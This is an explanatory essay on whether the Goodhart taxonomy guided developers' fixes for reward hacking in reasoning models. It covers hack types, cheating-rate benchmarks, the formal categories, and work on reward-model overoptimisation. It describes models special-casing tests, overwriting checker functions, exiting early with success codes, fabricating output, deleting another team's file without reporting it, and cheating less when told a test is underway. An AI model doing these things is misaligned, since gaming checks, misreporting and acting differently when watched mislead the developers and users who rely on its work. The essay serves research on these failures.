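# Did Goodhart categories shape how developers fixed reward hacking?

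## Reward hacking in reasoning models and the four Goodhart categories

Reward hacking is scoring well with a grader in a way the developer did not intend, without doing the task. The grader assigns the reward during training, and can be a suite of automated tests, a fixed rule, a learned model of human preferences, or a second language model acting as judge. Many kinds of systems that learn from rewards do this, but it has become especially visible in reasoning models, the language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

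In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant published *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a short essay that describes four ways a measure fails once somebody optimises for it and gives some advice for each. Garrabrant worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. Reasoning models did not exist yet, but some of the fixes their developers have since adopted for reward hacking look much like his advice.

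### The training loop

Training starts with a task inside an environment, which is the set of files, tools and grader that the model works with. For a programming task, the environment might hold a written problem, a folder of code, a terminal and a set of tests. In each attempt, the model reasons at length, edits some files, perhaps runs the tests, and stops. The grader then returns a number, the reward, which is often 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in low-scoring attempts less likely. This process repeats with new tasks over a very large number of attempts.

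Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem, earning a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes the tests and 0 for each that fails. If two pass, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so the update weights the two passing attempts by +0.75 and the six failing attempts by −0.25. If one passing attempt solved the problem and the other fooled the tests, both still get +0.75, because the algorithm uses only the reward. The reward is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the developer wants, which is working code.

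### Three hacks

The simplest hack is to special-case the visible tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the prime numbers below n, and the tests check that it returns 4 for n = 10 and 25 for n = 100. A model can pass both tests with a function that returns those two answers for those two inputs and does nothing useful with any other number. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) report in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that the AI company Anthropic traced such behaviour in its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet at least partly to training that had rewarded it. They also tested for this hack by giving models programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. A correct program fails that test, so a program that passes all of the tests has gamed the specification.

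A second hack is to overwrite the test function, which a model can do in a carelessly built environment that lets it edit the tests. If a function called "check" compares the program's output with the right answer, the model can replace it with a version that always returns "true". *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what new models can do, describes models modifying the tests or scoring code to raise their scores, often successfully. Researchers now build benchmarks with such openings. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets programming problems in an environment where an agent can easily edit the test files, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes tampering with functions that matter to the evaluation among its available shortcuts.

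The remaining hack is to exit early with a success code. When a program stops, it returns a number to the operating system, and by convention 0 means that nothing went wrong. Some graders check only that number, so a model can pass by writing code that exits with 0 before the first test runs. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic each described this hack from their own coding environments.

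Reward hacking also occurs outside programming tasks. In one experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked models to complete a batch of small data-entry tasks, one of which had an empty description file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed this, opened the scoring code, and saw that it checked only the format of each answer. It then made up a correctly formatted summary of a nonexistent article. In another experiment, models had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter but had too few valid sales to reach their quota, and some logged invalid ones. The researchers count an action as a hack if it scores highly on the evaluation function and neither developers nor users intended it.

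MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes. The model often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

### How common hacking is now

Reinforcement learning appears to be a cause of reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, in which developers had made the second model by giving the first one reasoning training. In all four pairs the second model hacked more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The 32% increase came from a pair whose starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, and the next smallest was 56%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, which is consistent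 with much of the training being in coding and mathematics. Part of the rise may reflect greater competence, because the starting models sometimes got too little done in the complicated settings to have any chance to cheat.

The broadest public comparison of current models comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, which launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The tracker gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates vary widely, even between models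 from the same company. Small differences between the best-scoring models mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Crossing a boundary while pursuing a goal is a somewhat different failure from special-casing a test, but the headline percentages include both.

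Measured rates are higher for some leading models on other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rate also depends heavily on circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

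A low benchmark score may also not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used an environment where Claude Fable 5.2 was known to cheat, and told the model in one line at the top of the prompt that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a few days, and its author calls it tentative. But if a model behaves better when it knows about a test, it may also behave better when it only suspects one, and 4.1% would then underestimate how often users encounter cheating.

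### Goodhart's law and the four categories

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, and people have since applied it to areas such as school tests and hospital targets. Garrabrant divided the phenomena it covers into four categories. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then defined those categories more formally and subdivided some of them.

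In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M. Each possible state of the world has a value for both, and the regulator accepts only the states whose M is above a chosen threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting on M in this way destroys the relationship between M and G that made M worth using.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest category and the only one that nobody can escape. Here the measure equals the goal plus noise:

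M = G + X

where X is random error. Selecting for a high M selects for a high G, but it also selects for a lucky X. Garrabrant's everyday example is height as a measure of basketball ability. Height really does help, yet a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably lose to the best player, who by Garrabrant's account stands only six foot three.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let G and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that some option scores M = 3. How much of the 3 is real? G and X have exactly the same distribution, so the score gives no reason to credit one of them more than the other, and each has an expected value of 1.5. The general formula gives the same answer:

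E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

The expected true value is half the score. Under the threshold rule, a regulator who accepts every option that scores 3 or more gets an average score of about 3.5 but an average true value of about 1.75. With a more accurate measure, whose noise variance is 0.25, an option that scores 3 would have an expected true value of 2.4, compared with 0.6 if the noise variance were 4.

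In the regressional case, optimizing the measure is certain to disappoint but need not do harm, because a higher score always means more of the goal on average. An option that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2, but that is still more than the 1.5 expected from an option that scores 3.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship observed among ordinary cases may fail among extreme ones because the extreme cases differ in kind. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at eight foot eleven, would have struggled to play at all. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

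Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which this happens. In what they call model insufficiency, the measure rests on a simplified picture that is roughly right where people gathered the data. Someone fits a straight line to a curve, for instance, and then selects for cases far out along the line, where the curve has bent away. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some point a:

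G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

If a = 10, x = 0 and y = −8, a score of 10 goes with a true value of 10 + 0 = 10, and a score of 11 with a true value of 11 − 8 = 3. The regulator who pushes the score from 10 to 11 therefore loses 7 of the 10 points of true value. Similarly, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was designed for, and the usual relationship between its readings and wind damage then no longer holds.

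*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a more abstract example, in which two positively correlated quantities, M and G, each average zero, and every point outside a large circle around the origin is discarded. The point with the highest M out of a hundred will probably have a good G too, because the two are correlated. Under extreme pressure, when the point is chosen from an astronomically large number, the circle's boundary determines the outcome, and the chosen point lies next to the rightmost point of the circle, where M is at its maximum and G is zero. Without the circle, this failure disappears but the regressional shortfall remains.

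In both categories so far, the regulator only chooses among states that already exist, whereas causal Goodhart requires an intervention. A measure can correlate with a goal because the goal causes the measure or because a third factor causes both. In either case, raising the measure directly does not change the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, observes that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and takes up basketball practice. Practising does not make the person taller, although selecting good basketball players would find people who are taller than average.

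In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal treatment, the regulator might intervene on a shared cause of the goal and the measure, on an intermediate step between them, or on the measure itself. They call the last metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who alters grades. The grades rise although the pupils have learned nothing more, and they no longer carry information about learning. In 2017, before language models had access to terminals, Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good example of causal Goodhart from AI, because most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would arise.

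Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. Once that agent knows which measure the regulator uses, it has a reason to make high values of that measure coincide with what it wants. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height.

In the formal model for this case, the regulator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is the part of the measure unrelated to that goal. After seeing this measure, the agent steers by its own, M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's goal. If X averages zero, M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over all possible states. But the regulator keeps only the states with high M_R, which tend to have high X. Among those states, M_A does track G_A, so the regulator's selection helps the agent achieve its own goal.

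In a second form of the adversarial case, the regulator rewards the agent for the measure, so the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus M_R. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story, perhaps only a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The agent raises the measure through a cause that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be fixed, in this case cobra farming.

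Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four effects often occur together, and that an adversary can work through any of the other three. The category also depends on whether the person altering a metric is the one relying on it. A teacher who alters grades commits metric manipulation if the teacher relies on those grades, but the same act is adversarial if a school uses them to judge the teacher.

### The law, the categories and ordinary caution

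A developer can distrust a reward without any of this theory. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that AI researchers "have long known" that AI systems find and exploit loopholes in the tasks people give them, and that developers must therefore design training tasks carefully. An engineer who sees a model overwrite the tests needs only this general wariness to decide to make the test files read-only.

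According to Goodhart's law, a measure will stop tracking its goal under enough pressure to optimize it. The law doesn't specify how the measure will fail or what to do about it. An engineer who mentions the law while locking test files has named the concern, but might have locked the files without knowing the law.

Garrabrant's categories are more specific than Goodhart's law because they separate four mechanisms, which have different remedies. For example, holding back from extreme scores suits the extremal case, while keeping the measure secret suits some adversarial ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that their categories do not match the original discussions of Goodhart's law and related laws, since nobody had set those out formally. A reference to Goodhart's law in a developer's paper is therefore weak evidence that the developer used the categories.

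When developers changed how they train reasoning models to stop reward hacking, did one of the four categories help them choose or design each change, or did they arrive at it through engineering experience or some other way?

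## What would count as evidence that the categories shaped a fix

A category can guide an engineer only if it comes with advice. *Goodhart Taxonomy* ends its description of each category with a few lines on mitigation. The table summarizes that advice and the limits Garrabrant put on it.

| Category | Garrabrant's advice | Limits he stated |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Still pick the option with the highest proxy value. Use a proxy more tightly correlated with the goal. To learn the true value of the choice, measure it with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. | The first proxy will still overestimate the true value. |
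| Extremal | Use regularisation or quantilisation. Choose a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads into a very different domain. | None. |
| Causal | Select among options by their proxy values instead of acting on the proxy. Before acting on it, check that the proxy causes the goal. | Selecting is not always possible. |
| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret, or choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little control over the result. | Secrecy is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary, and the simple proxy is not a good plan. |

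### How the advice works

In the regressional case, Garrabrant wanted the second proxy as a check on the first and did not propose combining them. In the earlier example, the goal and the noise each have variance 1, so an option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. A second measure of that option, with independent noise, will average 1.5 and so reveal the overestimate. If someone instead selects on the average of the two measures, the noise variance halves, and an option whose average is 3 has an expected true value of 3 × 1/1.5 = 2. The choice is better, but neither measure can then provide an unbiased check, because both were used in the selection.

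Garrabrant notes that people already keep a check of this kind when they set aside some training data for testing. So this advice came into the taxonomy from machine learning, and a developer who uses held-out tests may have learned the practice from machine learning too.

Regularisation means subtracting a penalty from the score that grows as a solution becomes more complicated or moves further from familiar cases. Suppose the score rises by one point for each step away from the familiar, and the penalty for d steps is d²/20. The search then maximises d − d²/20 and stops at d = 10. With half the penalty, it would stop at d = 20. Regularisation therefore helps only if somebody has a rough idea of where the measure stops being trustworthy. This advice was also old, and engineers routinely use regularisation against overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does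 badly on anything new. Garrabrant counts many examples of overfitting as extremal Goodhart.

A quantiliser ranks a set of ordinary options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction. Suppose one of 1,000 ordinary attempts at a task is a disastrous hack with the highest score. Always choosing the highest-scoring attempt would select the hack every time, but picking at random from the top 100 would select it only 1% of the time. Picking from the top tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely to be chosen as picking at random from the whole set. This gives little protection when hacks are common, because if the top 100 attempts are all hacks, the quantiliser will always pick one.

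*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the reasoning behind such restraint. Typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and optimising too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. Garrabrant mentions quantilisation without explaining it, as if his readers already knew it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) credits a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues with a similar proposal, which is to aim for a random sample of top-tier outcomes.

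To avoid causal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends selecting among existing options where possible. Picking the best of several finished algorithms by their test scores does not alter the algorithms, so causal Goodhart cannot arise. Where people do change the proxy's value, Garrabrant recommends first checking that the proxy causes the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example where this check would help. Long answers tend to be good because informative answers are often long, so a learned grader comes to favour length, and the model's answers grow longer without getting better. Padding some answers on purpose and asking people to judge them would show that length alone does not improve an answer.

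Garrabrant had the least to offer on adversaries. Keeping the proxy secret might work against ordinary ones, as when an employer does not tell staff which figures it judges them by. His other idea was to use a very simple proxy, and his example was a trip to Mars. A complicated search for a plan might find one that builds a superintelligence, which gets people to Mars and also kills them. A search for the fastest possible trip would perhaps reject that plan as too slow. He told readers not to rely on this ("it is just all I have") and added that the fastest trip would probably involve acceleration that humans can't handle.

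The advice for extremal Goodhart is to avoid optimising very hard. So a developer who followed the taxonomy would have had to decide which category a hack belonged to before choosing a fix, and a design document might well show evidence of that decision.

### The list of remedies from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed six causes of reward hacking and ten possible remedies eighteen months before the taxonomy appeared. Its running example is a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess in an office, so it closes its eyes. Goodhart's law is only one of the six causes. The example given for it is a robot rewarded for using up cleaning supplies, which normally go down as work gets done, so it pours bleach down the drain. Tampering with the sensor or circuit that computes the reward falls under a separate cause, called environmental embedding. A model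 that overwrites its tests would also belong there.

| Remedy in Amodei and colleagues | What it involves | Nearest advice in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | Make the reward function an agent that hunts for cases the trained system rates highly and people rate low | None |
| Model lookahead | Reward the agent for the future states it plans, so that planning to replace the reward function costs it reward | None |
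| Adversarial blinding | Prevent the agent from learning how its reward arises | Secrecy |
| Careful engineering | Verify and test the code, and use a sandbox to isolate the agent from its reward signal | None |
| Reward capping | Limit the maximum reward | Stopping short of extreme proxy values |
| Counterexample resistance | Train learned graders to withstand inputs that would fool them | None |
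| Multiple rewards | Combine several proxies by their average, their minimum or another rule | A second proxy, in part |
| Reward pretraining | Fix the reward function before the agent begins to act | None |
| Variable indifference | Steer optimisation away from chosen variables, such as the reward function itself | None |
| Trip wires | Plant a vulnerability and stop any agent that exploits it | None |

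Even the fixes that match a category match it only loosely. Amodei and colleagues would combine several proxies into one reward, whereas Garrabrant would hold one back. Amodei and colleagues also warn that some bad behaviour may fool all the proxies in the same way. They point out that a cap on reward rules out rare, extremely high-reward strategies but doesn't stop the robot that closes its eyes. Pass-or-fail rewards in programming tasks are already capped at 1, and models hack them anyway. They describe blinding as "cross-validation for agents". Cross-validation means testing a model on data kept out of its training, an older practice that both the 2016 list and the 2017 taxonomy draw on.

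The ten do not include quantilisation, the causal check or the very simple proxy, all of which Garrabrant suggested. His influence would be easiest to recognise in a fix that used one of these, although others also advocated quantilisation.

The 2016 list was closely connected, through its authors, to the laboratories that later trained reasoning models. John Schulman, one author, worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, another author, was also there by December 2016, when he and Jack Clark wrote *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, and he later co-founded Anthropic. The post describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

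They suggest three remedies, which are learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and training on many similar games so that the agent infers that the goal of a race is to finish. They refer to "imperfect but easily measured proxies" but do not mention Goodhart. People at OpenAI were thus discussing reward hacking in terms of proxies a year before the taxonomy, so the word "proxy" in a later document is not evidence that its writers had read Garrabrant.

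### Fruitfulness and influence

A taxonomy can be fruitful in Kuhn's sense without changing what any engineer does, so fruitfulness would not show that the categories shaped a fix. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists fruitfulness with accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity as a standard for judging theories. A fruitful theory reveals new phenomena, or previously unnoticed relationships among known ones. The taxonomy may already meet this standard if readers had not seen the connection between regression to the mean, the winner's curse (the tendency of the winning bidder to have overestimated the prize) and the other familiar effects that Garrabrant placed under the regressional heading.

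*Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* distinguishes the usual sense of fertility, in which a theory makes successful new predictions, from the philosopher Ernan McMullin's more permissive sense. For McMullin, a theory is fertile if, over its whole history, scientists keep modifying it to fit new observations in ways that develop naturally from the existing theory. He took such a history as evidence that the theory describes something real. Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 subdivision of the categories is a modest example of this kind of development.

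In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Imre Lakatos argued that a research programme progresses when changes to it lead to predictions of new facts and some of these come true. It degenerates when its defenders only adjust it to fit facts already known. By that standard, it would count in the taxonomy's favour if somebody had used it in 2018 to predict that models would overwrite their tests, but using it to classify that hack in 2026 would count for very little.

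These standards concern how a theory relates to the facts, whereas influence on practice concerns what people did and why. A theory's correctness doesn't determine its influence, because engineers may never have read a correct theory and can rely heavily on a muddled one. They might also have chosen a fix because of the taxonomy even if it predicted nothing new. Keas (2017) likewise lists applicability separately from fruitfulness among twelve virtues of good theories.

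### Two attempts to trace technology back to research

What people did and why is a historical question. In the 1960s, the US government paid for two large studies of this kind, which reached opposite conclusions.

The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research money had paid off. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, such as the Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft. They looked for science or technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, and traced every new element back to an "event", the project's term for a new idea and the first work that tested it. They started from the finished weapon because researchers seldom know all the uses others will find for their results.

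The search went back only to 1945 and took about three months for each system. It found 710 events, and by the project's own estimate a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many. Technology made up 91% of the events and science 9%. Science not directed towards a practical need made up about 0.3%.

The National Science Foundation, a large funder of undirected research, responded to Hindsight's early results by commissioning *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES covers five innovations, including oral contraceptives, the video tape recorder and the electron microscope, and has no 20-year limit. Some of its histories go back to the 1850s. The history of magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computer memory, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of all the events in the study were research done without a particular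 application in mind, and such research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

A 20-year window would explain only part of the disagreement. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened 20 years before the innovation. If 70 out of 100 events were undirected, the window would keep only 21 of them. It would keep between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how late the development work came. The undirected share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is a large drop but still leaves it far above 0.3%.

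The rest of the gap must come from other choices. The Hindsight teams mostly studied upgrades of existing weapons, while the TRACES teams studied new civilian inventions, and the two projects sorted events by different definitions. Each sponsor also got a finding that suited it. Hindsight counted the transistor the same as any minor improvement. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that people who didn't know wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids could hardly have invented the transistor, and much of that physics lay outside the window.

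Dates matter in the same way for reward hacking. A search that starts in December 2017 will find the taxonomy, followed by fixes that resemble it. A search that starts in June 2016 will also find the list by Amodei and colleagues, and one that starts earlier still will find the ordinary practice of setting data aside.

### Grading a fix

Four grades can describe how strongly the record ties a fix to the taxonomy. "Documented use" means a developer's record shows that the developer used a category to help choose or design the fix. "Mention only" means a document names Goodhart's law or a category, but no choice depends on it. "Unlinked match" means the fix agrees with the taxonomy's advice, but nothing in the record connects the two. "No counterpart" means the taxonomy contains no advice resembling the fix.

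Grading the evidence starts with the date of the fix. If developers were using the fix before December 2017, it cannot have come from the taxonomy, though the taxonomy may have helped it spread or led someone to choose it over another fix.

The reason the developers gave at the time is also evidence. The timing matters because people can fit almost any fix into some category once they know it worked. For instance, after a developer makes test files read-only to stop a model from overwriting them, anyone can call the overwriting causal Goodhart, because the model acted directly on the measure, or adversarial Goodhart, because the model had a goal of its own. Neither label shows how the developer decided to lock the files. Even a label in the original paper may not have influenced the fix. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* discusses causal and adversarial Goodhart under separate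 headings, but those headings organize a discussion of results and don't show that either category was a reason for choosing a fix.

Developers often don't say why they chose a fix. Companies publish little about their training environments, and an engineer may have picked up an idea in conversation. If a fix matches one of the categories but its developers don't mention the taxonomy, that doesn't show that the taxonomy had no influence or that they discovered the idea independently. The omission is some evidence against influence when a team explains at length how it arrived at a fix, including the failures and earlier papers that led to it.

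Looking for an earlier source guards against a subtler mistake. Garrabrant and a developer may agree because both learned from machine learning, as with set-aside test data. Their agreement is then real, but the taxonomy did nothing to bring it about. (This is, as it happens, the structure of causal Goodhart.)

Comparisons can suggest whether the taxonomy affected a fix. If several teams with no visible connection to Garrabrant adopted the same fix at about the same time, developers would probably have arrived at it without the taxonomy. If a team had one fix planned, sorted the failure into a category and then changed its plan, the taxonomy probably caused the change.

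A hypothetical laboratory in 2025 starts scoring its model on a second set of tests that carries no reward. If the engineers wrote that they had classified the problem as regressional and therefore wanted a measure with independent errors, that would be documented use. If they opened their paper with a line about Goodhart's law and then described the tests as routine, it would be mention only. If they wrote only that scores on the visible tests had stopped predicting real performance, it would be an unlinked match, and the fix more likely came from the much older practice of setting data aside. If they had instead moved the tests to a machine that the model could not reach, the fix would have no counterpart, however well it worked.

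## Learned graders: limiting optimisation and combining several graders

A learned grader, usually called a reward model, predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. It may misjudge kinds of answers that those pairs don't include, and a language model under training soon produces such answers. Developers can respond by limiting how hard the model optimises against the grader, or by using several graders so that the mistakes of any one matter less. Both responses resemble Garrabrant's advice, and the best-known papers measuring the problem discuss his categories by name, so if developers documented using the categories to choose any fix, it should be one of these.

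### Measuring overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

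They optimised the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward, and training changes the language model itself.

Both methods move the model's behaviour away from where it started, and the researchers measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimised model is to give it than the original model was. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the optimised model gives. Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula:

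KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, the curves followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

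The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it stops rising. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives a peak gold score of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the gold score has fallen to 1.16, although the proxy's score for the chosen answer has kept rising.

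The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Such advance predictions are rare in work on Goodhart's law.

One of their sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Single questions are noisier than the averages, but the example also shows that the gold model is rather bad at grading riddles. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, and the researchers say that it does not capture the further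 error from the gap between a reward model and what people want.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

### What the categories added to the analysis

The researchers chose the formulas by trial, rejecting power laws and a version with log(1 + d) because these needed an extra parameter or extrapolated worse. They brought in the taxonomy only afterwards, in their discussion, citing Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 version.

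They think regressional Goodhart appears in the α term. The proxy score and the first part of the gold score both rise roughly in proportion to d, but the gold part rises more slowly. They interpret this difference in slope as selection for noise. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation pushes the answers outside the range the proxy was trained on.

Part of this reading was useful because the regressional category gave the researchers a definite prediction. They pointed out that with independent, normally distributed noise alone, as in the earlier calculation, the expected gold score must keep rising with the proxy score. Their measured gold scores rose and then fell, so either the noise did not meet those assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

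Causal and adversarial Goodhart had less influence. The researchers expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so nobody could use the curves to tell which of Garrabrant's remedies applied. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They also saw no sign of such effects in their data, since a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. They warned that this might not hold for stronger models.

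The likeliest case of documented use is their analysis of retraining. A developer can stop from time to time, collect fresh human judgements of the model's current answers, and train a new reward model on them. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all of them together earn:

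R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, the gold score is 5.4 with a single reward model and 8.2 with four in succession. Without the β term the score would be 10, so retraining recovers 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost. The extra term contains β but not α, so retraining does not reduce errors in the α term, which the researchers identify with regressional Goodhart.

That is a useful result, and the categories helped to produce it. The algebra alone shows that α stays the same, but the regressional reading gives a reason: a new reward model trained in the same way is just as noisy as the old one. An engineer who wanted to reduce that loss would need a more accurate reward model, as Garrabrant advised. (Sheer size may not be enough, because α barely changed between the smallest and largest proxies in the reinforcement-learning runs.)

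Still, the researchers did not choose or design retraining because of the analysis. They took it from existing practice, citing a paper that Bai and colleagues had published earlier in 2022, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* does not list it as a remedy. They also did not change the procedure because of their findings. Retraining therefore counts as mention only, though the categories contributed more here than that label suggests. If another developer had cited the result as a reason to improve the reward model instead of retraining it more often, that would have counted as documented use.

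### Limits on divergence and early stopping

Since the gold score rises and then falls, the simplest fix is to stop optimising near the peak. A developer can end training early or subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and a penalty coefficient of 0.1 lowers the answer's reward by 0.23.

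Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the model's proxy score but did not improve its gold score. It only made the gold score settle sooner. They add that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

A KL penalty is a form of regularisation, which was Garrabrant's advice for extremal Goodhart, but it protects against rare hacks less well than his other suggestion, quantilisation. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 ordinary attempts was a hack, and a quantiliser kept the share of hacks to 1%. A model that hacks 20% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only:

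0.2 × log(0.2/0.001) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.999) = 0.88 nats

That is about as much as picking the best of five or six answers. The divergence is an average, so a model can stay within a tight limit while making one answer 200 times as likely. Gao and his co-authors note more generally that a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

They also found that reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

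*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) ties where to set the limit on optimisation to the amount of preference data behind the reward model. In the paper's model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers then beats the average by about σ√(2 log n), and picking it produces a divergence of roughly log n. A divergence of K therefore improves quality by at most about σ√(2K).

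The data set a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Only some share p of those answers is relevant to any one question. Nobody can therefore do better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, however much divergence they allow. The two ceilings together give:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

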